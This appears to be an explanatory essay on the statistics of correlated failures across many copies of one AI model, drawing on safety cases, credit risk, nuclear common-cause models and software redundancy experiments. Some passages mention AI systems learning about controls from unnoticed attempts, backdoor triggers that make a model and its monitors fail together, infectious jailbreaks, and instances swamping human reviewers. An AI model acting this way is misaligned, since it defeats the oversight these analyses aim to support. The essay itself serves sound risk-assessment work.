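# Estimating the risk from many copies of one AI model when their choices are correlated

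## What does the independent-trial calculation assume?

A large language model's behaviour depends on its weights, a very large set of numbers that the developer fixes in training. The developer can then load the same weights onto many machines and run thousands or millions of sessions at once. One session might draft a letter while another edits code or operates a web browser unsupervised. To judge how dangerous such a deployment is, an assessor has to use evidence about single sessions to estimate the risk from all of them. An independent-trial calculation is any estimate that does this by combining the probabilities for single sessions as if the outcome of one carried no information about the outcome of another. That assumption holds for rolls of dice, but sessions of one model share their weights, usually much of their instructions, and sometimes a channel for messages, so their outcomes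 may be correlated.

### Models, instances and dispositions

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, distinguish a model from an instance. A model is a particular set of weights. An instance, or copy, is the model plus the text in its context window, which consists of the instructions, the conversation so far and whatever the model has already written. An instance is therefore one running session, which may not correspond to one piece of hardware. *Where is the Mind?* (2026), a philosophical paper on what should count as one AI individual, notes that several machines may process a single conversation, and prefers to count the model as it runs on one conversation, regardless of the hardware. Counting this way also suits risk assessment, because harm results from what happens in a session, wherever it runs. The fleet is all the instances of one model that run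 during the period an estimate covers.

Two instances given identical text can produce different output, because the software normally draws each next fragment of text at random, using probabilities the model computes. Each draw becomes part of the input to the next step, so a small early difference can grow into a different chain of reasoning and a different action. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) sampled many outputs from one query and recorded the fraction that showed a given behaviour, which they call the query's elicitation probability. Many queries that seemed to fail at drawing out dangerous instructions had a small elicitation probability above zero. An instance therefore has a per-instance failure probability (the chance that it does a particular harmful thing on one task or over one stated period) even when the weights and the prompt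 stay fixed.

The weights determine the model's disposition, meaning what it tends to do in a given kind of situation. Random sampling produces variation around that disposition rather than giving each instance a new one. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about the same case five separate times, then asked repeatedly for a numerical probability from each of the five chains of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers to a case lay between the chains, so the instances had diverged. Yet answers from one chain helped to predict the decisions that followed from another, which Smolin and Wilder take as a sign that instances of one model tend to hold similar beliefs. Their cases concerned kidney disease screening, a party game and the results of survey experiments, none of which closely resembles harmful conduct.

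### Why the fleet needs its own figure

Developers and regulators make decisions about whole deployments, which consist of many copies of a model. They increasingly use safety cases to frame these decisions. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) defines a safety case as an organised argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for the particular setting in which it will operate. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) dates the technique's formal introduction to the British nuclear industry in 1965. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) gave the AI version a numerical form, in which the developer argues that the probability of the AI systems causing a catastrophe during a deployment window is below a threshold, such as 0.1%. The claim covers everything the developer deploys, which in the paper's example includes OpenAI's millions of GPT-4 instances, the contractors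 who review flagged outputs, and the procedures for changing the deployment.

If a million instances are independent, a 0.1% threshold for the whole group allows each instance a risk of about one in a billion. That figure depends heavily on the independence assumption. Some harms would also not show up in any per-instance figure. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) recommends setting risk limits both per episode and for the whole fleet, because agents that coordinate can breach the fleet limit while each episode stays within its own. It also assumes that the correlation between failures in a fleet on one base model is near one, and so gives no credit for diversification. This assumption is the opposite extreme from independence, and it also needs evidence.

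### Three calculations

The most familiar use of independence is scaling up. Suppose each of N instances fails with probability p. All of them get through without a failure with probability (1 − p)^N, so the chance of at least one failure is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

For p = 1 in 10,000, the chance of at least one failure is 63% in a fleet of N = 10,000, about 10% in a fleet of 1,000, and nearly 100% in a fleet of 100,000.

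Clymer and colleagues call this formula the "naive model" and reject it. The reason they give, which is unrelated to shared weights, is that a developer who catches one instance in a competent attempt at something catastrophic may withdraw all the others. The risk is then the chance that an attempt succeeds before the developer catches one. If the attempts are independent, and each succeeds with probability s and ends in detection with probability c, that chance is s/(s + c), which is 5% when s is 1% and c is 19%. But they do not accept independence here either, because an unnoticed attempt can teach the AI systems something about the controls and so improve the odds of the next.

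A more careful version of the scaling formula gives every query its own probability. Jones and colleagues define aggregate risk as 1 − ∏(1 − pᵢ), where pᵢ is the elicitation probability of the i-th query and the product runs over all queries in the deployment. Evaluation sets hold hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day, and much of the risk comes from rare queries that a small test is likely to miss. Jones and colleagues therefore extrapolated from the highest elicitation probabilities in the test. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse fell within a factor of ten of the true value. They also found that aggregate risk could be high even when no single query had a high elicitation probability. However, multiplying the probabilities still assumes that the outputs are independent once the queries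 are fixed.

Assuming independence also lets designers count redundant safeguards as reducing risk. If k safeguards each miss a dangerous action with probability p, and they miss independently, the probability that all of them miss it is p^k. Three checkers that each miss 1% of dangerous actions would all miss the same one only once in a million. Clymer and colleagues illustrate the principle with car brakes. A brake cable that very rarely snaps will eventually snap in some car, so engineers might give each wheel its own brake system and rely on the systems not failing at the same moment. An AI developer might likewise have several "watchdog" models review a working model's actions.

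The three checkers' individual miss rates are compatible with a joint miss rate anywhere from zero to 1%, so the one-in-a-million estimate, which assumes independence, could be too low by a factor of up to 10,000. The assumption does not always matter so much. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) works through an imaginary caregiving robot whose three safety layers hold with probabilities 0.95, 0.90 and 0.92. Multiplying these gives a probability of 0.787 that all three hold, and the probability is at least 0.770 however the layers depend on one another. The danger lies in multiplying small failure probabilities, though the error can be noticeable even when failures are common. In *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026), two agents running on one model failed together on 36.3% of missions, where multiplication predicted 14.6%.

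The remaining use runs in the other direction, from a clean test record to a rate. Suppose n trials produce no failure. If the true rate were π, such a record would turn up with probability (1 − π)^n. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that probability has fallen to 5%, so that

(1 − π)^n = 0.05, which gives π = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The approximation works, and is called the "rule of three", because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very nearly −3. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* to surgeons reporting operations with no deaths or complications, when n is above 30. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* explicitly assumes that the n patients are independent and all face the same probability of harm.

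Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies this arithmetic to tests in which evaluators try to provoke a model into harmful output. If the trials are "approximately independent", an evaluator needs 299 prompts without a harmful answer to have less than a 5% chance of wrongly clearing a model with a 1% harm rate. For a harm rate of 1 in 10,000, the evaluator needs about 30,000 prompts.

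Thirty thousand clean sessions give an upper bound of 1 in 10,000, and the scaling formula turns that bound into 63% for a fleet of 10,000. The 63% is the risk if the true rate equals the upper bound, not an estimate of the actual risk. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that 95% bounds, which analysts choose to be conservative, can backfire in further calculations. They recommend carrying forward the whole range of plausible rates with their probabilities. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* notes that when an analyst combines several such bounds, the pessimism compounds beyond the stated 5%. Neither objection concerns the independence assumption, but if the tests share a cause of success, the bound may not be conservative.

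### What the formulas take for granted

All three calculations assume that there is a definite rate, that it is the same for every trial, and that no shared influence acts on the outcomes. The first two treat the rate as known, while the rule of three is used to bound it.

The calculation assumes a common harm rate. This is a strong assumption because, as Kaur insists, a harm rate does not belong to a model alone. It also depends on how the evaluator elicits behaviour, the scoring rule, the threat considered and the sampling protocol, and changing any of these changes the rate even with the same weights. But the assumption does not require all tasks to be equally risky. Tasks may differ widely in risk, and the scaling formula still gives the right answer with the pool's average rate, as long as each instance's task is drawn independently from the same pool. The formula becomes unreliable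 when many tasks turn risky together.

Test records alone seldom show whether these assumptions hold. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) studies statistical bounds on the chance that an AI agent completes a multi-step task within a budget of attempts. It cautions that the bounds depend on assumptions that audits do not test, and that changing those assumptions can substantially change the certified budget.

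The assumption about shared influence can fail even when no trial affects another. People misunderstand this assumption most often, because it sounds as if it concerned only cause and effect between trials. Suppose half the coins in a bag land heads 90% of the time and the other half 10%, and you draw one coin and toss it repeatedly. The first toss has a 50% chance of heads. After one head, the chance of a second is 82%, even though the tosses don't affect each other, because the first head is evidence that the coin favors heads. The probability of ten heads in a row is about 17%, compared with 1 in 1,024 for ten independent tosses at 50%.

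An analyst can treat a coin's tosses as independent only if they know its bias. This is conditional independence, meaning that outcomes are independent once some shared fact is known. For a fleet, the shared fact may be the model's true failure rate. Smolin and Wilder's statistical analysis has this form. For each case, they posit one hidden number, the model's degree of belief, and treat sixteen different answers about the case as independent given that number. For highly capable models, the hidden number predicted answers held back from the analysis well, ranking them correctly in roughly 80% to 95% of comparisons. An analyst who ignored it would count sixteen agreeing answers as sixteen separate pieces of evidence, when they largely repeat the same one.

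People disagree about whether a deliberate choice has a probability at all. Here, "probability" covers both an assessor's uncertainty (the 82% above) and a sampling frequency (the coin's 90%). Some safety arguments avoid part of the difficulty. In what Clymer and colleagues call a control argument, the analyst assumes that an untrusted system pursues its best available strategy for causing harm, then asks whether it would succeed.

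### How copies of a model break the assumptions

Even if each session is modeled as a flip of the same coin, the outcomes are correlated when the coin's bias is unknown. Nobody knows exactly how often a model's disposition leads to harm, but every copy has the same rate. A failure in one session is therefore evidence about all the others, even though the sessions don't affect each other. This changes some fleet totals a great deal and leaves others unchanged.

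Shared circumstances can correlate the outcomes of different instances even when the average rate is known. A trigger is a condition that makes an instance act on a disposition, and a shared event may expose many instances to the trigger at about the same time. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* lists some of the things that agents share besides the base model, including prompt templates, tool definitions, and the document collections they search. A change to any of these can affect every agent that depends on it. Clymer and colleagues describe a case in which someone has secretly trained the models to misbehave when they see a certain phrase. If the working model and its monitors all read the phrase, they can fail at once, and the p^k calculation no longer holds.

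Finally, the calculation assumes no contact between instances, meaning no channel through which one instance's behaviour can influence another's. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) distinguishes agents that respond similarly to common information from agents that pass errors to one another through a network. Clymer and colleagues cite an experiment with an infectious jailbreak, an input that makes a model break its rules and pass the same input on to other models, so that it could spread through a population exponentially. With this kind of contact, outcomes remain dependent even for an assessor who knows the model's true failure rate and all the circumstances its copies share, because one instance's output has become part of another's input.

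## Which totals change when copies share a disposition?

For a given per-instance failure probability, the expected number of failures in the fleet is the same whether or not the copies share a disposition. A shared disposition does change how far the actual number may stray from the expected one, the probability that at least one copy fails, and the probability that a great many do, sometimes by factors of thousands.

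### The expected number of failures

Number the instances from 1 to N, and let Xᵢ equal 1 if instance i fails and 0 if it doesn't. The number of failures in the fleet, K, is the sum of all the Xᵢ. The expected value of each Xᵢ is just the probability that instance i fails, since the zeros add nothing to the average. If that probability is μ for every instance, then

E[K] = E[X₁] + E[X₂] + … + E[X_N] = Nμ.

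Dependence between instances changes how their failures cluster, but not the expected number of failures. This follows from the linearity of expectation, the rule that the expected value of a sum equals the sum of the expected values, whether or not the terms are independent. Suppose each of two instances fails 10% of the time. If they always fail together, there is a 10% chance of two failures, so the expected number is 0.2. If they never fail together, there is a 20% chance of one failure, which again gives 0.2. If they are independent, there is an 18% chance of one failure and a 1% chance of two, which also gives 0.2.

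A developer who only wants the average yearly total of some small, repeated harm can therefore get it by multiplication alone. But μ must be averaged over everything the assessor is unsure of, including whether the model has a bad disposition that nobody has found.

### How far the actual number can stray

The variance of K is its average squared distance from Nμ, and the square root of the variance, the standard deviation, measures the typical distance. The variance of a sum equals the variances of its terms plus a covariance for every ordered pair of different terms. Each Xᵢ has variance μ(1 − μ). The intraclass correlation ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of two instances from the same fleet, so each pair has covariance ρμ(1 − μ). With N instances and N(N − 1) ordered pairs,

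Var(K) = Nμ(1 − μ)(1 + (N − 1)ρ).

When the correlation ρ between any two copies' failures is zero, the variance of the number of failures is the same as for independent trials. Otherwise, that variance is multiplied by 1 + (N − 1)ρ, where N is the number of copies, because each copy can fail alongside N − 1 others. A correlation of about 1 in 10,000 therefore doubles the variance in a fleet of 10,000, and about one in a million doubles it in a fleet of a million.

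An uncertain shared rate produces a correlation of this kind. Let P be the fleet's true failure rate, which the assessor does not know, and let μ be its mean. The instances are conditionally independent given P, so any two of them both fail with probability P². *Topics in Probability, Parametric Estimation and Stochastic Calculus* (2025) derives the same product for any pair of yes/no outcomes that depend on one hidden rate. Averaged over the possible rates, the chance that both fail is E[P²]. If the outcomes were independent it would be μ². The difference is the covariance, and E[P²] − μ² is also the definition of the variance of P. Dividing by μ(1 − μ) gives

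ρ = Var(P) / (μ(1 − μ)).

If the assessor knows the rate exactly, ρ is 0. If the only possible rates are 0 and 1, so that either every copy fails or none does, ρ is 1.

### Three fleets with the same average

Three hypothetical fleets each have 10,000 instances, and each instance handles one task. In the independent fleet, the assessor knows that the failure rate is 1 in 10,000. In the uncertain fleet, there is a 1% chance that training has left the model with a disposition that makes each copy fail 1% of the time, and otherwise the failure rate is zero. In the all-or-none fleet, there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that every copy fails, and otherwise none does. Any single instance has the same 1 in 10,000 chance of failing in all three fleets.

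| Fleet (N = 10,000, μ = 1 in 10,000) | ρ | Expected failures | Variance | Chance of at least one failure | Chance of 50 or more | Average number of failures when there are any |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0 | 1 | 1 | 63% | practically nil | 1.6 |
| Uncertain | 0.01 | 1 | 100 | 1% | 1% | 100 |
| All-or-none | 1 | 1 | 10,000 | 0.01% | 0.01% | 10,000 |

In the independent fleet, the chance of at least 50 failures is about 1 in 10⁶⁵. In the uncertain fleet, the bad disposition would produce about 100 failures, with a standard deviation of 10, so a fleet whose model has it would almost certainly have at least 50. The chance of at least one failure and the chance of at least 50 are therefore both about 1%, which is the chance that the model has the disposition.

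Watching two copies would not be enough to detect the correlation in the uncertain fleet. The chance that both fail is one in a million, compared with one in 100 million for independent copies, so an observer would expect to see no failures in either case. An assessor could not estimate ρ even from a great many pairs from one model, because they would all share a single value of P. The assessor would have to compare many separately trained models. Yet a fleet of 10,000 contains about 50 million pairs, and the slight dependence within each pair adds up to 99% of the variance in the total.

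Running more copies does not remove this uncertainty. With a million independent copies, the expected number of failures is 100 and the standard deviation is 10, so the total is fairly predictable. With a million copies in the uncertain fleet, there is a 99% chance of no failures and a 1% chance of about 10,000. As *Topics in Probability, Parametric Estimation and Stochastic Calculus* explains, when trials share a hidden rate, the observed frequency converges to that rate, which is itself random. A larger fleet only lets the developer measure its rate more precisely.

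Uncertainty about something all the copies share correlates their outcomes, but known differences between copies do not. A 1% chance that every copy has a 1% failure rate is therefore different from certain knowledge that 1% of the copies have that rate. Suppose the assessor knows that 100 of the 10,000 copies have tasks with a 1% failure rate and that the others cannot fail. The expected number of failures is again 1, but the chance of at least one is 63% and the chance of 50 or more is close to zero, much as in the independent fleet.

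μ and ρ do not determine every total either. The uncertain fleet has only two possible rates. If the assessor instead spread the probability over a continuous range of rates, using a beta distribution with the same mean and ρ, the chance of at least one failure would be about 4.5% instead of 1%, and the chance of 50 or more would be about 0.6%. Estimating a tail probability therefore requires a fuller model of the dependence.

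### When correlation raises the risk and when it lowers it

With the mean held fixed, a shared uncertain rate lowers the chance of at least one failure, from 63% in the independent fleet to 1% in the uncertain fleet and 0.01% in the all-or-none fleet. The chance of no failures at a given rate P is (1 − P)^N. Plotted against P, this curve bends upwards, so its average over several possible rates is at least as high as its value at the average rate.

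Correlation can greatly raise the chance of many failures, but only up to a limit. If the expected number of failures is 1, the chance of 50 or more cannot exceed 1/50, or 2%, because anything higher would by itself push the expected number above 1. The chance is 1% in the uncertain fleet, half of this maximum. As ρ rises further, it falls to 0.01% in the all-or-none fleet, where the same expected number of failures comes from a rarer and much larger event. The expected number of failures beyond the fiftieth keeps rising with ρ, from practically zero in the independent fleet to 0.5 in the uncertain fleet and 0.995 in the all-or-none fleet.

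Banks have studied the same mathematics for decades because a bank may hold thousands of loans that are each unlikely to default but all depend on one economy. *Robust Bernoulli Mixture Models for Credit Portfolio Risk* (2024) treats defaults as independent once a common factor is known, and proves that stronger dependence on that factor makes the total loss riskier in convex order. This means the average loss stays the same while the expected excess over any threshold stays the same or rises. The paper also shows that when some borrowers' chances of default do not rise steadily with the factor, the total loss is no riskier than if every borrower's chance rose together with the others'. For a fleet, the corresponding worst case is that the same circumstances make every instance more likely to fail.

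Bastide and Crépey (2024) reach a similar result in *Provisions and Economic Capital for Credit Losses* for models in which a borrower defaults when a hidden variable crosses a threshold. Raising the covariance between the hidden variables never lowers the expected shortfall, which is the average loss in the worst few percent of cases. They also study contracts that pay out on only one slice of a portfolio's losses. As correlation rises, the price of protection never rises for the first losses and never falls for the largest, but no general rule covers the slices in between. The fleets follow this pattern. A contract that paid out only on the first failure would pay exactly when at least one instance failed, so its fair price would drop from 63% of the payout in the independent fleet to 1% in the uncertain one.

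The choice of risk measure can reverse the ranking of the fleets. Perrier (2025), in *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk*, argues that AI models are mostly evaluated in isolation and recommends borrowing measures from finance. One is value at risk, the level that losses stay within with a chosen probability. At 95%, it is 3 failures for the independent fleet and 0 for the other two, which makes the independent fleet look the most dangerous. Expected shortfall, the average loss over the worst 5% of cases, is about 3.5 failures for the independent fleet and 20 for each of the others. Perrier mentions the usual criticism that value at risk ignores how losses are distributed beyond the chosen level, and all the correlated fleets' failures fall in the worst 5% of cases. His examples concern AI components at different stages of a workflow, but the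 measures also apply to copies.

An assessor therefore has to identify the kind of harm before calling a correlation good or bad. Some harms need only one instance. If one instance publishes working instructions for a dangerous pathogen, a second instance that does the same adds little harm. The relevant total is then the chance of at least one failure. For a given mean, treating the copies as independent trials overstates that chance, by a factor of 63 in the uncertain fleet.

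Other harms add up, as when instances send customers wrong bills or delete files they should have kept. The average damage is then the same in all three fleets, and a developer who could absorb any loss might be indifferent between them. Real developers, however, can repair only a limited number of errors. If staff can repair 50 and the rest become permanent losses, the expected number of permanent losses rises from practically zero to almost 1 as the fleet becomes more correlated.

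Some harms require more than one instance, such as swamping the human reviewers so that dangerous actions get past them. For these harms, the independent-trial calculation can make a serious risk look impossible. Which fleet is most dangerous also depends on how many instances the harm requires. If 50 are enough, the uncertain fleet is the most dangerous of the three, with a 1% chance of causing the harm. If it takes 5,000, the uncertain fleet is practically safe, and only the all-or-none fleet has an appreciable chance, of 0.01%.

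The total also depends on timing, because a developer may withdraw the whole fleet after the first failure. If the sessions run one after another and the developer notices every failure immediately, the fleet can have at most one failure. The expected number of failures then equals the chance of at least one, which is 0.63 in the independent fleet and 0.01 in the uncertain fleet. Early warning helps more when failures share a cause, because the first failure reveals the risk in the other copies. It doesn't help if all the copies act at the same moment.

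All these comparisons hold the mean fixed, but in practice a newly recognised disposition usually raises it. Suppose the independent fleet, whose copies ordinarily fail at a rate of 1 in 10,000, also has a 1% chance of a disposition that makes every copy fail a further 1% of the time. The expected number of failures doubles from 1 to 2. The chance of at least one failure rises only from 63.2% to 63.6%, while the chance of 50 or more rises from almost zero to 1%. An assessor who tracked only whether the fleet had any failures would hardly notice the change.

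### Independence once the weights are fixed

Someone who knows how these systems run may object that the correlation reflects only the assessor's uncertainty about the fleet. On this view, a fleet with fixed weights and separately drawn tasks has a definite failure rate and independent outcomes, so no actual fleet has a ρ of 0.01. The assessor is considering two possible fleets, one with a failure rate of 1% and the other with a rate of zero, and the independent-trial calculation is exactly right for each.

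The objection is correct when the rate is known and the tasks are unrelated. An assessor who knew that the rate was 1% should treat the instances as independent and conclude that failures are practically certain. One who knew that the rate was zero should conclude that there will be none. The 63% figure comes from putting the average of these two rates into the scaling formula, and it is wrong for both possible fleets.

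A developer deciding whether to deploy does not know which of the two fleets it has, so it has to calculate the chance of a failure under each possible rate and then weight the results by how likely each rate is. That gives 1% × 100% + 99% × 0%, or 1%. Averaging the rates before applying the formula gives a different answer because the formula is not linear.

The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti reached the same conclusion from a weaker starting point, which does not presuppose that a true rate exists. Outcomes are exchangeable, for a particular assessor, if relabelling the instances makes no difference to the probability of any pattern. Failures in instances 3 and 17 alone are then exactly as probable as failures in instances 40 and 912 alone. This is a reasonable attitude to copies of one model when the assessor knows nothing that sets one copy's task apart from another's. De Finetti's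 theorem applies to yes/no outcomes that would stay exchangeable however long the sequence went on. It states that some probability distribution F over rates exists such that any particular pattern of s failures in n trials has probability

∫ θ^s (1 − θ)^(n−s) dF(θ).

The formula treats the trials as independent at each possible rate θ, then averages over the rates. *Six Statistical Senses* (2022) identifies θ with the long-run frequency of failures and describes F as something an analyst can model in advance from what is known about that frequency. So an assessor who regards the copies as interchangeable is committed to averaging over an unknown rate, whether or not they believe that the rate is a fact about the world. The theorem can fail for a group that could not be extended. For example, if exactly one of two instances can seize a single opportunity, their outcomes are exchangeable but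 no hidden rate describes them.

Independence is the special case in which F puts all its weight on one rate, which is a stronger assumption than it sounds. If an assessor believed that the copies were independent at 1 in 10,000, then 100 failures in the first 1,000 sessions would not change the estimate for the next session. An assessor who would revise the estimate is not assuming independence. *One Probability, Two Roles* (2026) explains that, under exchangeability, the forecast for the next outcome is the expected value of the hidden rate given the outcomes so far. In the uncertain fleet, the forecast starts at 1 in 10,000 and jumps to 1% after the first failure.

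The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) addresses the same issue in NUREG-1855, its guidance on uncertainty in reactor risk assessments, and calls it the "state-of-knowledge correlation". Identical components share one uncertain failure rate because the analyst's knowledge about each of them comes from the same data. The NRC warns that an analyst who ignores this will underestimate both the mean risk and the uncertainty around it. The effect on the mean is consistent with the linearity of expectation, because damage to a reactor core generally requires a combination of failures, and the correlation changes the chance that several parts fail together. The same would apply to two monitors that were copies of one model. With the uncertain fleet's figures, both would miss a dangerous action once in a million times, whereas multiplying their average miss rates would give once in 100 million.

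The NRC prefers to simulate the plant many times with the correlation represented. For a fleet, each run would draw a new rate at random and use it for every copy. The NRC accepts that the effect of the correlation matters more in some assessments than in others, but says that including it is often easier than proving that it can be left out.

Wilson and Hunt (2000), of the Idaho National Engineering and Environmental Laboratory, disagree. They argued that risk analysts misunderstand what counts as correlated data, and that treating components as correlated because their failure rates come from the same distribution is overly conservative. They considered it more realistic to assume no correlation. Their case is strongest when the distribution describes real differences between parts. If each pump has its own rate and the distribution describes how those rates vary, learning that one pump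 is bad reveals little about the next. But copies of a model have the same weights, so they have the same rate on the same pool of tasks, and the distribution describes only the assessor's uncertainty about that rate.

### Inputs that are not separate draws

The objection also assumed unrelated tasks, but deployed instances often have related ones. Li, Sarna and Lin (2025), in *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models*, a study from the insurers Munich Re and Hartford Steam Boiler, observe that an error depends on both the model and the input, so similar models tend to go wrong on the same inputs. When they trained several kinds of model to predict Californian house prices, every pair had positively correlated errors, and the correlation was above 0.7 for some of the most similar pairs. Correlation was more widespread among language models they adapted to classify financial news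 than among image classifiers. These values are not estimates of ρ for a fleet, because the study compared different models and did not try to make them as accurate as possible. But copies of one model are more alike than similar models are, since only the input and the random sampling can make their outcomes differ.

If two instances receive related inputs, their outcomes are correlated even for an assessor who knows everything about the weights. Shared events can make the fleet's failure rate high on some days and low on others, so P itself varies, in addition to the assessor's uncertainty about it. *Six Statistical Senses* points out that finding the right variable to condition on is useful in practice because the data can then be treated as independent. For a fleet, that variable has to include the day's circumstances as well as the weights, and even this is not enough if the instances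 interact.

The uncertain fleet's row in the table can also apply when the developer knows the disposition perfectly. Suppose the copies fail 1% of the time on days when a certain trigger is present and never otherwise, and the trigger appears at random on one day in 100. For any single day, all the figures in that row, including ρ, stay the same, even though the developer has no uncertainty about the model. Testing the weights before deployment could resolve doubt about a disposition, but it could not reveal which days the trigger will appear.

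Over 100 days of running the fleet, the expected number of failures is 100 in both situations, but the chance of at least one failure differs. If the doubt is about the weights, the model either has the bad disposition or lacks it, so the chance is still about 1%. If the doubt is about the trigger, each day brings a new 1% chance, and the chance over 100 days rises to 63%.

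## What do engineers know about identical parts that fail together?

Nuclear engineers distinguish uncertainty about the failure rate that identical parts share from common-cause failure, in which one cause makes several parts fail. A flood might disable two pumps in the same room, or a maintenance crew might make the same mistake on both. Knowing how often each pump fails removes the uncertainty about the rate, but not the risk that a flood disables both. Similarly, a trigger that reaches every instance of an AI model on the same day could make many of them fail together.

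### The beta-factor model

Suppose a reactor has two emergency pumps, either of which can do the job alone, and each fails to start 1 time in 1,000. If they fail independently, both fail 1 time in a million. The beta-factor model adds one number, β, which is the share of a component's failures that strike all its twins as well. If each pump fails with probability Q, a shared cause disables both with probability βQ, and each pump fails on its own with probability (1 − β)Q. The chance that both fail is then approximately

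βQ + ((1 − β)Q)².

With β = 0.1, the probability that a shared cause makes both pumps fail is 1 in 10,000, and the probability that they fail separately at the same time is less than 1 in a million. Both pumps are therefore about 100 times more likely to fail together than the independent-trial calculation predicts, even though 90% of each pump's failures are independent of the other pump. For failures this rare, β is almost equal to the intraclass correlation ρ.

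Adding a third pump hardly reduces the risk that all the pumps fail. If the pumps failed independently, it would cut that risk from one in a million to one in a billion. In the beta-factor model, the risk stays at about 1 in 10,000 because the shared cause disables the third pump too. To reduce the risk, engineers have to weaken the shared cause, for instance by putting the pumps in separate rooms or having different crews service them.

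The model assumes that a shared cause always disables every identical part, but a real cause might disable only two pumps in a group of four. Reactor analysts in the United States therefore mostly use more detailed models of the same kind, such as the alpha-factor model, which has one parameter for events that disable exactly two parts, another for events that disable exactly three, and so on.

### Where β comes from

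Analysts estimate β by counting failures. Suppose the records for many pairs of pumps contain 90 events in which only one pump failed and 5 in which both did. That makes 100 pump failures, 10 of which came from events in which both failed, so the estimate of β is 10/100, or 0.1.

Estimating how often parts fail together from a shared cause takes a large archive of failure reports and a good deal of judgement. Staff at Idaho National Laboratory do this work for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). They search the event reports that plant operators file, along with two collections of equipment failure reports, then classify and code the common-cause events they find and use the results to estimate parameters for risk assessments. Analysts must also decide which parts to group together. The NRC looks for parts with a similar function, manufacturer, maintenance and environment. It acknowledges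 that uncertainties in common-cause modelling, including the choice of groups, can lead analysts to overestimate the risk.

An inspection may find a problem that the archive doesn't cover. When inspectors find a deficiency in one component, the NRC adjusts the probability of common-cause failure to account for the possibility that the other redundant components in its group share it. In the NRC's experience, this adjustment often accounts for much of the deficiency's importance. An assessor who sees one failure in the uncertain fleet raises the forecast for every other copy for a similar reason.

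Nobody has a comparable archive for the dispositions of AI models. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, note that records of AI failures rarely include exposure, such as the number of task-hours or tool calls, so failure rates cannot be calculated from incident counts. They use accounts of incidents only to classify causes. They add that evidence goes out of date when the model, its document collection or its tools change. A plant, by contrast, may run the same make of pump for decades.

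Estimating β for a disposition would be even harder. As with ρ, an analyst would need many separately trained models and enough harmful events among them to compare isolated failures with joint ones, but some of the harms that most concern assessors have never happened. A β estimated from arithmetic mistakes also might not apply to sabotage, since the two could have different triggers.

### Twenty-seven versions of one program

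Many pump failures come from wear, which happens separately in each pump. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) gives this as the reason hardware designers felt able to multiply failure probabilities. Software fails because of mistakes in its specification, design or coding rather than wear, and every copy of a program contains the same mistakes.

Engineers call such failures systematic. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini explain in *Modelling software design diversity* (2001) that a program that fails on a particular input will fail on it every time until someone corrects the fault. If two copies receive that input, both fail, which corresponds to a β of 1. Failures in use are still random, because nobody can predict which inputs will arrive. The program's failure probability is the total probability of the inputs it handles wrongly.

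In the late 1970s computer scientists proposed a remedy called N-version programming. Several teams write the program separately from one specification, and the system runs all the versions and takes a majority vote. This protects against design faults only as far as the teams make different mistakes. Designers assumed that versions written separately would fail independently, and some used the method in working systems. The Airbus A310, for example, had two different programs for its slats and flaps, and the system disconnected if their outputs differed.

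Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, directly tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They had students write 27 versions of a program that read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Nine of the students were at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine. All of them worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with one another. Each program had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that the tests would not remove the same faults from every version. Knight and Leveson then ran each version on a million more inputs and compared its 241 results for each input with those of a reference program that had already been run on several million tests.

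The programs were reliable individually. Six never failed, and the average failure rate was 0.07%. But at least two versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times the 126 expected from their individual rates if failures were independent. Three or more failed together on 704 inputs, when fewer than one such input in the million would be expected. Eight versions failed together on each of two inputs. One Virginia program failed on 323 inputs, and one Irvine program failed on all of them. If the two had failed independently, they would most likely have had no failures in common.

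Many of the shared mistakes were subtle. For example, the program had to check whether three points lay on a straight line. More than one student did this by measuring the angle at one of the points, but forgot that the points are in line when the angle is 180 degrees as well as when it is 0. In questionnaires, the students also named surprisingly similar parts of the problem as the hardest.

Redundancy still helped. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* reports an average failure rate of about 40 per million for a vote among three of the versions, compared with about 700 per million for a single version. If the versions had failed independently at the same individual rates, the vote's failure rate would have been about 1 per million.

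### The dispute over the experiment

The *Reply* responded to several years of criticism from Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), a leading advocate of N-version programming, and his former students John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph. They called the experiment a casual classroom exercise, with a small program and too little testing. They also cited their own six-version experiment, in which identical faults were rare. They predicted that a more rigorous development process would have removed most of the faults before the programs were accepted.

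Knight and Leveson answered that the UCLA experiment had counted identical faults in the code, whereas a voting system depends on whether the versions fail at the same time. Different faults can make versions fail on the same input, as many did in Knight and Leveson's experiment. They also found no evidence that the UCLA group had tested for independence. As for size, both experiments used programs that were tiny by industrial standards.

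The strongest part of their answer is a replication led by NASA, in which four universities produced 20 versions of another program using a development method close to the one UCLA recommended. Kelly himself took part. According to Knight and Leveson, this experiment also led researchers to reject the assumption that versions fail independently. Its report, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, cautions that redundancy's success against physical wear does not automatically extend to design faults.

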